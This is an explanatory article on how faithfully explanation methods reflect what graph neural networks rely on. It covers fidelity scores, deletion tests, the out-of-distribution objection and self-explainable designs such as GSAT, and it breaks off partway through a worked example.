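# Faithfulness of explanations for graph neural networks

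## Graph neural networks, their explanations and the meaning of faithfulness

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Many kinds of data take this form. For example, a molecule is a graph of atoms and chemical bonds, and a record of payments is a graph of accounts and transfers. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about a graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic or an account is fraudulent. It computes each prediction through a long chain of arithmetic that people can't interpret directly. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining predictions, usually by presenting part of the input graph as responsible for the result. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the network actually relied on. An explanation that looks sensible to an expert can still be unfaithful.

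A network trained on small molecules might be given one that contains nitrobenzene and a few other carbon rings, and label it toxic. Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens, written NO2) on one of them. Nitro groups on carbon rings are known to cause mutations.

### Message passing

Every node starts with a list of numbers, its features. For an atom these often record only the element: a one in the position reserved for carbon, say, and zeros elsewhere. The network then works in rounds, also called layers. In each round every node gathers the current vectors of its neighbours, merges them and combines the result with its own vector. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, write one round as

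$$h_u^{\ell} = \text{update}\left(h_u^{\ell-1},\ \text{aggr}\left(\{\{h_v^{\ell-1} : v \in N(u)\}\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_u^{\ell}$ is the vector of node $u$ after round $\ell$, $h_u^0$ is its feature list, and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. The double braces denote a multiset, a collection that may hold the same vector more than once. The function aggr (a sum or an average, for example) gives the same result for any order of the neighbours, since they have no natural order in a graph. The function update contains the weights that the network learns in training.

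Let C1 be the carbon in the nitrobenzene ring that holds the nitro group. After one round, C1's vector depends on the nitrogen and on C1's two neighbouring carbons. The oxygens don't affect it yet because they are bonded only to the nitrogen. In the second round, C1 takes in the nitrogen's updated vector, which depends on the oxygens. The carbon on the far side of the ring is four bonds from the nitrogen and five from the oxygens, so it needs five rounds before the whole nitro group can affect it. In general, each round extends a node's reach by one edge, so after $L$ rounds its vector depends only on its L-hop neighbourhood, the nodes at most $L$ edges away. Some designs avoid this limit by adding a "virtual node" connected to all the others, which lets information pass between distant nodes in fewer rounds.

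After the last round, a network for node classification predicts each node's label from that node's final vector. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of fraud detection in transaction networks and protein function prediction. A network for graph classification, such as one that predicts a molecule's toxicity, first merges the final vectors of all the nodes into a single vector, a step called the readout, and predicts one label for the whole graph from that. The difference matters for explanations because in node classification with purely local rounds, nothing more than $L$ hops from a node can influence its predicted label, whereas in graph classification the readout lets every atom influence the prediction, even in a network with one layer.

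### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

Write $G$ for the input graph. The explanation $R$ is a subgraph of $G$, and the complement $C$ is everything in $G$ outside it. Informally, $R$ should contain all the elements the network relied on and no others. Azzolin and colleagues turn this into three definitions:

- An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the complement changes the network's output.
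- It is strictly necessary if every change to the explanation, with the complement held fixed, changes the output.
- It is strictly faithful if it is both.

An explanation can satisfy one of the two conditions without the other. Suppose that the network gives a toxicity probability of 0.97 to any molecule that contains nitrobenzene and 0.03 to any that does not, and that the permitted changes are deletions of atoms and bonds. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates two flawed explanations of a mutagenic molecule that fit this example well. One contains the nitrobenzene and also some bonds from the other carbon rings. It is sufficient because no deletion in the rest of the molecule can break the nitrobenzene. It is not strictly necessary because deleting one of the surplus bonds leaves the output at 0.97. In the extreme case,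 the explanation is the whole molecule, which is always sufficient but worthless as an explanation.

The other flawed explanation contains only three of the nitrobenzene's bonds. Deleting any of them breaks the structure and drops the output to 0.03, so the explanation is strictly necessary. But it is not sufficient, because the nitrobenzene's other bonds lie in the complement, and deleting one of those has the same effect. Only the complete nitrobenzene with nothing added satisfies both conditions.

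Tan and colleagues themselves apply a looser test than the strict definitions. They check whether the explanation alone gets the same label as the whole molecule, and whether the molecule gets a different label when the explanation is removed. The second check misses surplus bonds, because deleting the whole oversized explanation would flip the label just as deleting the nitrobenzene would. The strict definition of necessity exposes them because it covers every change, including partial ones. All numerical faithfulness scores relax the strict definitions in some similar way.

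Under these definitions, a prediction can have no strictly faithful explanation when either of two structures in a molecule is enough to produce it. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) shows a mutagenic compound with two nitro groups. If the imagined network gives 0.97 for one nitrobenzene structure or for several, then either structure alone is sufficient and neither is necessary, since the other keeps the output unchanged. An explanation containing both is not strictly faithful either, because changing only one of them still has no effect. Azzolin and colleagues remark in a footnote that researchers tacitly assume that a set of truly relevant elements exists. This assumption can fail for a rule with an "or" in it.

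Whether an explanation is faithful also depends a good deal on what counts as a change. Deletion is the usual choice, but *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) generates altered molecules, one of which stops being mutagenic when the nitro group moves from the aromatic ring to another position. Deleting an atom can leave a structure that breaks the rules of chemical bonding, and McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, warn that the network may then be reacting to the broken structure rather than to the missing atom. Azzolin and colleagues point out that if changes can also include additions, a strictly faithful explanation might not exist, because an addition could introduce a pattern characteristic of a different class.

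### Faithfulness and plausibility

A chemist who sees the nitrobenzene highlighted will probably find the explanation convincing, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it matches the subgraph that people believe, or a dataset's makers know, determines the label. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, measure plausibility by comparing the explanation with the expected answer. The network affects that comparison only through the explanation, so a method that ignored the network and always highlighted nitrobenzene would score very well on toxic molecules.

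The two properties diverge when a network gets the right label from the wrong cue, and McCloskey and colleagues gave a clear example. They took molecules used to study binding to a protein called ADRB2 and relabelled them by their own rule, so the reason for every label was known exactly. A molecule counted as a binder if it contained a benzene ring joined by a chain of two carbons to a charged nitrogen group, NH2+. This gave 934 binders and 14,290 non-binders. A graph network trained on most of these molecules separated the two classes perfectly on the roughly 10% held back for testing.

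The team next used integrated gradients to score each atom's contribution to the prediction. The measure of agreement would have been 1.0 if the atoms named in the rule had always received the highest scores, and about 0.5 if the scores had been random. It was 0.11, and the scores consistently picked out only the NH2+ group. This low figure alone could mean either that the network had learned the wrong rule or that the method had explained the network badly. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that plausibility alone cannot separate these causes. McCloskey and colleagues therefore used the scores to guide changes to a molecule so that it no longer satisfied the rule. The network gave the original a binding probability of 0.999 and the altered molecule 0.995.

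So the network had apparently learned a shortcut, presumably because the collection held too few molecules that had the charged group but not the rest of the pattern. The plausible explanation of its predictions is the full pattern of ring, chain and nitrogen group. That explanation is unfaithful because it includes parts the network did not need; in the terms above, it fails necessity. The faithful explanation is closer to the NH2+ group alone, which an expert would mark as incomplete. One altered molecule is weak evidence of exactly which atoms the network used, but it is enough to show that the network had not learned the full rule.

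### Test data

Experiments on explanations use two kinds of data, one of which is synthetic. To make a synthetic graph, researchers generate a random base graph and attach a small pattern, called a motif, that determines the label. In BA-2Motifs, a small standard dataset, each graph contains either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle, and the label indicates which. Motif2 is larger, with 24,000 graphs in three classes. Its motifs are a house, a five-node cycle and a shape called a crane, attached to a ladder, a tree or a wheel. A further test set attaches the same motifs to a type of base that never occurs in training.

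People who build such datasets try to rule out shortcuts. In the Grid dataset of Longa and colleagues, half of 1,000 random graphs contain a 3 × 3 grid. The graphs with a grid have smaller bases, so a network cannot tell the classes apart by counting nodes. But planting a motif fixes only what determines the label, and the network may still have used something else. Longa and colleagues discard networks with a training accuracy below 95% to avoid explaining models that have learned nothing sensible, though the ADRB2 network would presumably have passed that filter easily.

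In real data, the determining subgraph is mostly unknown or disputed. The best-known examples are the molecules in MUTAG and the larger Mutagenicity collection, which has 4,337 molecules of about 30 atoms each. For Mutagenicity, *NICE* (2026) takes nitro and amino (NH2) groups as the correct explanation. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) says that the best explanation of a mutagenic molecule from MUTAG is the nitro group together with its benzene ring, and adds that the field lacks real-world datasets with known explanations. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that nitro and amino groups are customarily treated as ground truth, but declines to score explanations against them. A method's plausibility on these molecules therefore depends partly on which ground truth the experimenter chooses.

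Two other real datasets recur in this literature. MNIST superpixels are images of handwritten digits turned into graphs, with small patches of the image as nodes. In the coloured version that Azzolin and colleagues use, the colours change between training and test, and the digit is the part that should matter. SST2 contains about 70,000 sentences, each turned into a grammar tree with words as nodes and labelled positive or negative in sentiment. Azzolin and colleagues do not expect a fixed subgraph to determine the label in SST2, and the explanations they obtained tended to spread over the whole sentence.

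### Three views and what depends on them

Researchers disagree about how to get faithful explanations. Some train the network for its task alone and then explain it with a separate method. Others build the explanation into the network, so that one part (the extractor) selects a subgraph and another (the classifier) predicts from it. A third group keeps this two-part design and trains the network to select the subgraph whose link to the label holds in every domain.

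The choice matters in practice, most directly for debugging. The ADRB2 network had a perfect test result, and only an explanation that reflected its real behaviour led the team to the fault. Similar faults occur outside constructed examples. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* describes earlier findings that many drug-screening networks, of a type built for images, distinguished binding from non-binding molecules using only the molecule, not how it fits the protein. An explanation that was plausible but did not reflect the networks' real behaviour would have hidden this fault.

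Scientists hope that a network has found a regularity that people have missed. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* applied four explanation methods to GNNs that predict how drugs interact with proteins, and found that the highlighted atoms tended to be in direct contact with the protein. This is encouraging, but it is primarily evidence of plausibility. A chemist who wants to learn something new from the network needs to trust the explanation when it departs from expectation, and plausibility is no guide in those cases.

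Explanations are also used to check whether a decision depended on a protected attribute such as gender or skin colour. Dai and colleagues warn that GNNs can magnify bias in their training data, and suggest analysing explanations to check deployed models for biased predictions. *On Structural Explanation of Bias in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) looks for the edges that account for bias in the predictions of networks trained on credit and recidivism data. It tests faithfulness by checking whether the network still predicts the same label from the selected edges, which measures only sufficiency. For an auditor, the dangerous error is an explanation that omits something the network used. If a lender's network relies on an applicant's gender but the explanation shows only income and payment history, the auditor will clear a model that discriminates.

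## The case for explaining a trained network from outside

An auditor examining a lender's network needs to explain the one the lender has already trained and is using to decide on applications. An explanation of a different, more transparent network would be of little use. Post-hoc explainers suit this situation because they are separate methods applied after training. Each takes a trained network and one of its predictions, and returns the part of the input graph that it identifies as responsible for that prediction.

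Developers who explain a network from outside can train the most accurate predictor they know how to build, because the explainer doesn't change its weights. The same explainer can also explain many networks. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) is designed for any GNN that works by message passing, as most do. The paper contrasts this with attention weights, numbers that only some GNNs compute for each edge as they run. An edge's attention weight is also the same for every node's prediction, even though the edge can be essential for one node's label and irrelevant to another's.

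Above all, anyone who can run the network can test the explanation. If a subgraph is responsible for a toxicity prediction, deleting it should lower the predicted toxicity, and deleting everything else should not. McCloskey and colleagues exposed the ADRB2 network's shortcut similarly, by altering a molecule and running the network again. Such a test doesn't depend on what chemists expect the answer to be.

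### How GNNExplainer works

GNNExplainer is the historical model for this family of methods. It starts from a node's L-hop neighbourhood, or from the whole graph when the label belongs to the graph, and looks for a small subgraph $R$ from which the network would make the same prediction with as much certainty as possible. Leaving node features aside, Ying and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{R}\ MI(Y, R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

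$MI$ is mutual information, which measures how much information $R$ gives about the predicted label $Y$. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the network gives one label a probability of 1 and largest when it gives all labels the same probability. The first term doesn't depend on $R$ because the network is fixed. The task is therefore to minimise the second term, the uncertainty that remains when the network receives only $R$.

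A molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion subsets of bonds, too many to try one by one. The method therefore replaces the choice between keeping and deleting an edge with a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. It multiplies each edge by its mask value, runs the network on the weighted graph and computes a loss, which in simplified form is

$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M)) + \lambda_1 \sum_{e} \sigma(m_e) + \lambda_2 \sum_{e} H(\sigma(m_e))$$

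$A$ is the table of edges, $M$ holds one adjustable number $m_e$ per edge, $\sigma$ maps each of these numbers to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ denotes multiplication entry by entry. The first term is low when the masked graph still yields the predicted label $\hat{y}$ with high probability. The second is the size penalty. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.01, keeping one more edge raises the loss about as much as letting the probability fall from 0.85 to 0.84, so the mask value of an edge that contributes less than that will tend to fall. The third term pushes the values towards 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts the mask while the network's weights stay fixed, and at the end the method discards the edges with low values and returns the rest as the explanation.

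Ying and colleagues justify the move from subsets to a mask with an inequality that holds only under a convexity assumption, which they acknowledge neural networks don't satisfy. They rely instead on the observation that the results are often good. In their experiments on synthetic graphs, GNNExplainer identified the planted motif's edges 17.1% more accurately than the alternatives on average, and up to 43.0% more accurately on Tree-Grid, where 3 × 3 grids hang from a binary tree. On mutagenic molecules it highlighted a carbon ring together with NH2 and NO2 groups. These results are about plausibility, and on the synthetic graphs the team also set the explanation's size to that of the true motif, which a real user wouldn't know.

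*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves which edges the objective favours in a simple case, where the output depends on a sum of separate contributions from a node's neighbours. The best subgraph then consists of exactly the edges whose contribution is positive. It leaves out any edge that lowered the probability of the predicted label, even though the network used that edge.

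Later methods search differently. PGExplainer, as *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) describes it, treats edge selections as independent, and it trains one small network to produce masks for many predictions instead of fitting a new mask each time. SubgraphX scores whole subgraphs by their Shapley value, the average amount a part adds to the prediction when combined with different selections of the other parts.

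### Scores that test an explanation by deletion

Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to the label in question, $R$ the explanation and $C$ the complement. The two most common scores, averaged over $N$ graphs, are

$$\text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i) - f(R_i)\right] \qquad \text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i) - f(C_i)\right]$$

Fidelity minus is the drop in probability when only the explanation is kept, and fidelity plus is the drop when the explanation is removed. According to *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a low fidelity minus indicates that the explanation is sufficient, and a high fidelity plus indicates that it is necessary. Some papers replace the probabilities with 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

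GraphXAI, a library for evaluating explanations, uses a variant called unfaithfulness. It compares the network's whole list of label probabilities before and after deletion, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

$$KL(p_G \,\|\, p_R) = \sum_{c} p_G(c)\,\log\frac{p_G(c)}{p_R(c)}$$

where $p_G(c)$ and $p_R(c)$ are the probabilities of label $c$ on the full graph and on the explanation. The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical.

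The remaining two scores count how many graphs pass the label checks that Tan and colleagues use. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of sufficiency (PS) as the percentage of graphs for which the explanation alone gets the same prediction as the original graph, and the probability of necessity (PN) as the percentage for which removing the explanation alters the prediction. With $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ for the predicted label and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise,

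$$PS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(R_i) = \hat{y}(G_i)\right] \qquad PN = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(C_i) \neq \hat{y}(G_i)\right]$$

Suppose a network with two labels assigns a molecule a toxicity probability of 0.90. It assigns 0.85 to the explanation alone and 0.40 to the molecule without the explanation.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Better when |
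|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity minus | 0.90 − 0.85 | 0.05 | low |
| Fidelity plus | 0.90 − 0.40 | 0.50 | high |
| KL divergence | 0.90 ln(0.90/0.85) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15) | 0.011 | low |
| PS | 0.85 still means "toxic" | counts as 1 | high |
| PN | 0.40 means "not toxic" | counts as 1 | high |

This explanation is good by all five measures. If the last probability had been 0.55 instead of 0.40, fidelity plus would have fallen only to 0.35, but the molecule would have counted as 0 towards PN because the label would have stayed the same. The scores can therefore disagree. They also fail to detect some problems, which a later section covers. For example, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that fidelity ignores the size of the explanation, so presenting the whole graph as the explanation earns the best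 possible score.

### The out-of-distribution objection

The most serious objection to these tests is that deletion produces graphs unlike those in the training set, and the network may not be accurate on them. Zheng and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, where the explanation is the NO2 group. It has two edges, while a whole molecule typically has twenty or thirty. The 0.85 in the worked example may therefore reflect how the network happens to treat very small graphs. The 0.40 is just as ambiguous, because of the broken structures that McCloskey and colleagues warned about.

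The user wants to know what the network relied on when it classified an intact molecule. Its response to a strange graph, such as a fragment of that molecule, is still its behaviour, but may come from a different part of what it learned.

One early remedy, a method for images called ROAR, retrains the model on inputs from which the supposedly important parts are missing, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity* that the shape of what is missing can reveal the class, so the retrained model may get the label right from that alone. They also note that the procedure needs a new model for every explainer under comparison. Retraining also makes it harder to audit a particular network, because the test examines a different one.

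### Smaller deletions and fine-tuning

Robust fidelity, the repair that Zheng and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper, leaves the network alone and deletes less. Let $S_\alpha$ be a random selection that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. The new scores are

$$\text{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G) - f(G - S_{\alpha_1}(R))\right] \qquad \text{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G) - f(R + S_{\alpha_2}(C))\right]$$

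where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over graphs and random selections. The first deletes a random share of the explanation. The second keeps the whole explanation and a random share of the rest. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores back, and setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ changes nothing in the graph, so both scores are always zero. The team chose 0.1 and 0.9, which means that about a tenth of the edges in question disappear, and averaged over 50 samples.

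To test the scores, they built explanations of known quality by taking the planted motif, removing up to 90% of its edges and adding up to 90% of the edges outside it. They then used Spearman correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, to check whether each score ranked these explanations by their distance from the true motif. Because a worse explanation should have a lower fidelity plus and a higher fidelity minus, the ideal values are −1 and 1. For a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, trained on MUTAG, the correlations for the ordinary scores were only −0.190 and −0.276, so the one for fidelity minus was weak and had the wrong sign. The robust versions reached −1.000 and 1.000. Results on most of the other networks and datasets were similar.

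The exception was Tree-Grid with a graph isomorphism network (GIN), another common type. The robust scores there were 1.000 and −0.993, almost exactly the reverse of the right order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this type of network generalises poorly on this dataset. If so, the network may not rely on the grid at all, and a faithful score should then disagree with the motif. The experiment therefore can't show whether the score failed or the test was wrong to assume that the network relies on the motif, and the successful results depend on the same assumption.

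Small deletions also make the scores harder to interpret. When an explanation has two edges and $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, 81% of the random selections delete neither edge. The average drop will be small even if the network depends entirely on the pair. Robust fidelity is therefore better for ranking explanations of similar size than for judging a single explanation.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng and colleagues raise two objections of their own to the robust version. A network may respond unreliably to even a slight change, and a fixed fraction of a large explanation is still a large deletion. Their remedy is to fine-tune the network briefly on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their elements missing at random. These gaps don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak its choices, and one fine-tuned network serves for all comparisons. The test then never deletes more than the network met during fine-tuning.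 For an input of $n$ elements and an explanation of $s$ elements, the rate becomes

$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

and a matching cap applies to the complement. In a graph of 30 edges with $\beta = 0.1$, the test would delete at most three edges, even if the explanation had ten and the original rate was one half.

The experiments added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so the right ranking was known in advance. For GradCAM explanations on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the correlation should have been −1. Ordinary fidelity scored 0.81, retraining 0.99, robust fidelity 0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60. On another image collection, Tiny ImageNet, robust fidelity and F-Fidelity both reached −1.00, so the extra fine-tuning step doesn't always make a difference. The main experiments cover images, time series and text but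 not graphs, where losing one edge can change a structure more than losing a few pixels changes a photograph. Fine-tuning also removes part of the appeal of post-hoc explanation, because the scores describe a slightly altered network.

F-Fidelity also partly addresses the problem of size. Under idealised assumptions, including an explainer that ranks the elements correctly, Zheng and colleagues prove that the score rises until the explanation contains all the most influential elements, and falls once the explanation is large enough. Plotting the score against size could then show how big an explanation should be.

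OAR, a method for graphs, uses adversarial robustness to judge explanations. It rates an explanation highly if the prediction changes little when the explanation stays fixed and the rest of the graph changes. SimOAR is a faster, simplified version.

### Noise in place of deletion

*NICE*, from August 2026, traces part of the trouble to the mask itself. It tested explanations known to be correct. If bad explanations were the only cause of the strange graphs, correct ones should have left the network's internal vectors near their usual values, but they didn't. A mask value of 0.5 halves the message passing along an edge, which shrinks the total signal as well as removing information. Suppose one edge carries 20% of a layer's total squared message size. Masking it at 0.5 leaves a quarter of its share, so the layer's total falls to at most 85%. The loss builds up from layer to layer, an effect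 the paper calls scale drift. A changed prediction may therefore come from the weaker signal overall rather than the loss of specific information.

The proposed alternative replaces part of each message with noise of the same strength. If $m$ is the message, $\epsilon$ a vector of the same length in a random direction, and $\rho$ a number between 0 and 1, the network receives

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

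At $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. Its expected squared length is the same for every $\rho$, because the random direction makes the cross term average to zero. NICE looks for the smallest set of restored messages that keeps the prediction stable over many draws of the noise. It then scores each edge by how much restoring its message helps along the path from full noise to that solution.

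On average across eight datasets with known explanations, NICE improved on the best competing method by 8.67% in recall (the share of correct edges it found) and by 7.57% in AUC-ROC (how well the scores rank correct edges above others). On the Benzene task, though, D4Explainer had a recall of 96.8 against 82.6 for NICE, and on Alkane-Carbonyl the older GNNExplainer had a better F1 score, which balances recall against precision. These figures measure agreement with the known explanations, but NICE also preserved the network's predictions better than its competitors when the explanations were small.

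A separate comparison in the same paper is less reassuring, because noise barely distinguished correct explanations from random ones on average. On a task about counting rings in molecules, the normalised drop in the prediction for the correct explanation was 0.57 under masking but only 0.02 under noise. A random explanation of the same size had a drop of 0.04 under noise. On a second ring task, the drops were 0.14 for the correct explanation and 0.13 for the random one. *NICE* presents this as evidence that the type of perturbation makes the difference, but it could equally mean that this noise destroys too little of what the network needs. The method's good rankings on the same tasks show that some signal survives, but the averages suggest that a single prediction under noise would be a poor test of an explanation. And although the noisy messages have a typical strength, their random directions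 may be just as far from what the network was trained on as a missing edge.

### Edges that act together

Strange inputs are not the only difficulty. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, argue that the explanations themselves often have the wrong form. They treat an explanation as a simpler function $p$ that should imitate how the network's output $F$ changes when the graph changes slightly from $G$ to $G'$. Their measure, general unfaithfulness, is the average squared error of that imitation:

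$$\Delta(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(p(G) - p(G') - (F(G) - F(G'))\right)^2\right]$$

A feature attribution gives each edge one importance score, which implies that the effects of several edges add up. In a GNN with more than one layer, they generally don't. Suppose a path runs from node a through b to c, and c adds 1 to the output for a. The information from c has to cross both edges, so deleting either edge or both lowers the output by 1. Adding the two edges' separate effects would predict a drop of 2. Wang and colleagues prove that a GCN with several layers is locally linear in its node features but not in its edges.

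They object that a subgraph explanation can be faithful in their sense only if the network behaves the same way around the subgraph as around the full graph, which GNNExplainer's objective does not ensure. The objective favors the highest possible probability for the label, regardless of the network's original confidence, so a subgraph that gives the label a probability of 0.99 would score better than one that reproduces the original 0.90.

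Their remedy is KEC, short for k-hop Explanation with a Convolutional Core. It imitates a network of $M$ layers with

$$p(X, A) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{\top} N(A^k)\, X\, w_k$$

$X$ holds the node features, $e$ selects the node to explain, and $N$ rescales the table. The $k$-th power of $A$ counts the routes of $k$ steps between each pair of nodes, so the formula can represent effects that depend on several edges at once. KEC randomly perturbs the graph (200 times in the experiments) and finds the weights $w_k$ that best match the resulting changes. An edge's importance is then the gradient of $p$ with respect to that edge.

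The main results below are for Cora, a graph of scientific papers linked by citations, and BA-Shapes, a random graph with house motifs. Lower values are better. The "soft" version of GNNExplainer keeps the low-scored edges at reduced weight. A saliency map uses the network's gradient as the score. The linear fit is the best additive explanation the same sampling procedure could find.

| Method | Cora, edge weights shifted by up to 0.5 | Cora, half the edges deleted on average | BA-Shapes, half the edges deleted on average |
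|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 3.81 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| GNNExplainer (soft) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.35 |
| PGExplainer | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Saliency map | 0.0007 | 0.38 | 1.57 |
| Linear fit | 0.0023 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| KEC | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The Cora deletions support the claim about nonlinear effects, since KEC's error is far below that of either additive method, but the linear fit beats KEC on BA-Shapes. The case against subgraph methods is also weaker than the paper's wording suggests. GNNExplainer comes second on the Cora deletions when its low-scored edges are left in, so much of its error comes from discarding them. Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that such edges are not noise. SubgraphX exceeded their limit of ten minutes per node, so the results provide no evidence about it. KEC also has an advantage because it minimises the quantity that the table reports, and the out-of-distribution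 objection applies to a graph with half its edges missing.

In another check, which bears more directly on faithfulness, they saved copies of a network at successive stages of training and explained each one. Soft GNNExplainer and PGExplainer seemed to find the relevant edges even when the network was still performing badly, so their explanations are plausible but probably not faithful.

Additive scores can also err in the opposite direction. In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that the two bonds in a nitro group, for example, contribute far more together than the sum of their separate effects. In a deletion test, this happens when one bond can partly substitute for the other, so that removing either one changes the prediction little but removing both changes it a lot. A method that deletes one edge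 at a time will miss the pair.

Their method, SeeExplainer, deletes groups of edges. It divides the graph into clusters, or "granular balls", around the nodes with the most neighbours, and splits a cluster when its two halves have a higher combined ratio of edges to nodes than the whole. It then deletes each cluster, and each edge between clusters, and records the drop in the output. The explanation consists of the clusters and connecting edges whose deletion causes a larger drop than the average for a single edge. The grouping uses only the shape of the graph, so a cluster may not be something the network processes as a unit.

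Chen and colleagues report the difference between fidelity plus and fidelity minus, as a percentage, on ten datasets. For a GIN on Mutagenicity, SeeExplainer scored 78.6, the next best method 55.6 and GNNExplainer 5.5. But SeeExplainer selects its pieces by deletion and is also scored by deletion, which gives it an advantage. Chen and colleagues also averaged each method's score over five sparsity levels, from 0.5 to 0.9, although SeeExplainer has no size setting and its score barely changed between levels. Fidelity doesn't penalise large explanations, so part of SeeExplainer's lead may come from keeping more of the graph.

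## The case for building the explanation into the network

Deletion tests can be unreliable because they feed fragments to a network that was trained on whole graphs. Self-explainable GNNs avoid this mismatch because they are trained on selected subgraphs from the start. An extractor selects a subgraph and passes it to the classifier. That subgraph is also the explanation, so nobody has to search for one after training.

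### The argument from design

The general case against post-hoc explanation predates most of this work on graphs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

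An explanation can match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in her datasets, so an explanation based on race could match most of the predictions even if the model never used race. She argues that an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

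She also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features like these. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

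Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*, apply the argument to graphs with a design called GISST. They argue that post-hoc methods can mislead because they play no part in the model's learning, whereas a built-in explanation is one the model used in its computation. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, which introduces GSAT, object that post-hoc methods search for explanatory subgraphs using a fixed network that was not trained to process subgraphs, so it may miss the information in a good one. With a harder search, the explainer can find subgraphs that produce the right labels in the training data by coincidence. On MUTAG, PGExplainer and a similar method called GraphMask found good explanations in their first five to ten passes through the data. After that, their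 training loss kept falling while the explanations got substantially worse. A user without the correct explanations to compare against wouldn't know when to stop training.

If the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, its output can't depend on anything else. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers generally consider built-in explanations more trustworthy for this reason, but later questions that trust.

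Rudin's reasoning applies only in part to these networks. A person can follow the whole calculation of her three-rule model, but not that of the extractor and the classifier, which are both neural networks. The extractor also processes the entire graph before it selects anything. Rudin objects that a saliency map shows the user which part of an image a network uses but not what it does with that part, and the same is true of a highlighted nitro group.

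### One molecule, step by step

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, write the design as

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

where $e$ is the extractor, $g$ the classifier and $f$ the whole network. Suppose GSAT receives the toxic molecule with nitrobenzene and a few other carbon rings. The extractor runs several rounds of message passing, which give every atom a vector. For each bond, a small network then takes the vectors of the two atoms and returns a relevance score $p_{uv}$ between 0 and 1. Let the scores be 0.98 for the bonds of the nitrobenzene and 0.70 for all the others.

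GSAT's extractor and classifier share one GNN and differ only in their last layers. During training, GSAT randomly keeps or drops each bond, with a probability that depends on the bond. It almost always keeps a nitrobenzene bond but drops any other bond in 30% of the passes. The classifier runs its own message passing on the remaining graph, merges the atoms' vectors and returns a probability of toxicity. Gradient descent then adjusts both parts together, using a smooth approximation of the random choices, so the extractor learns which bonds help the classifier.

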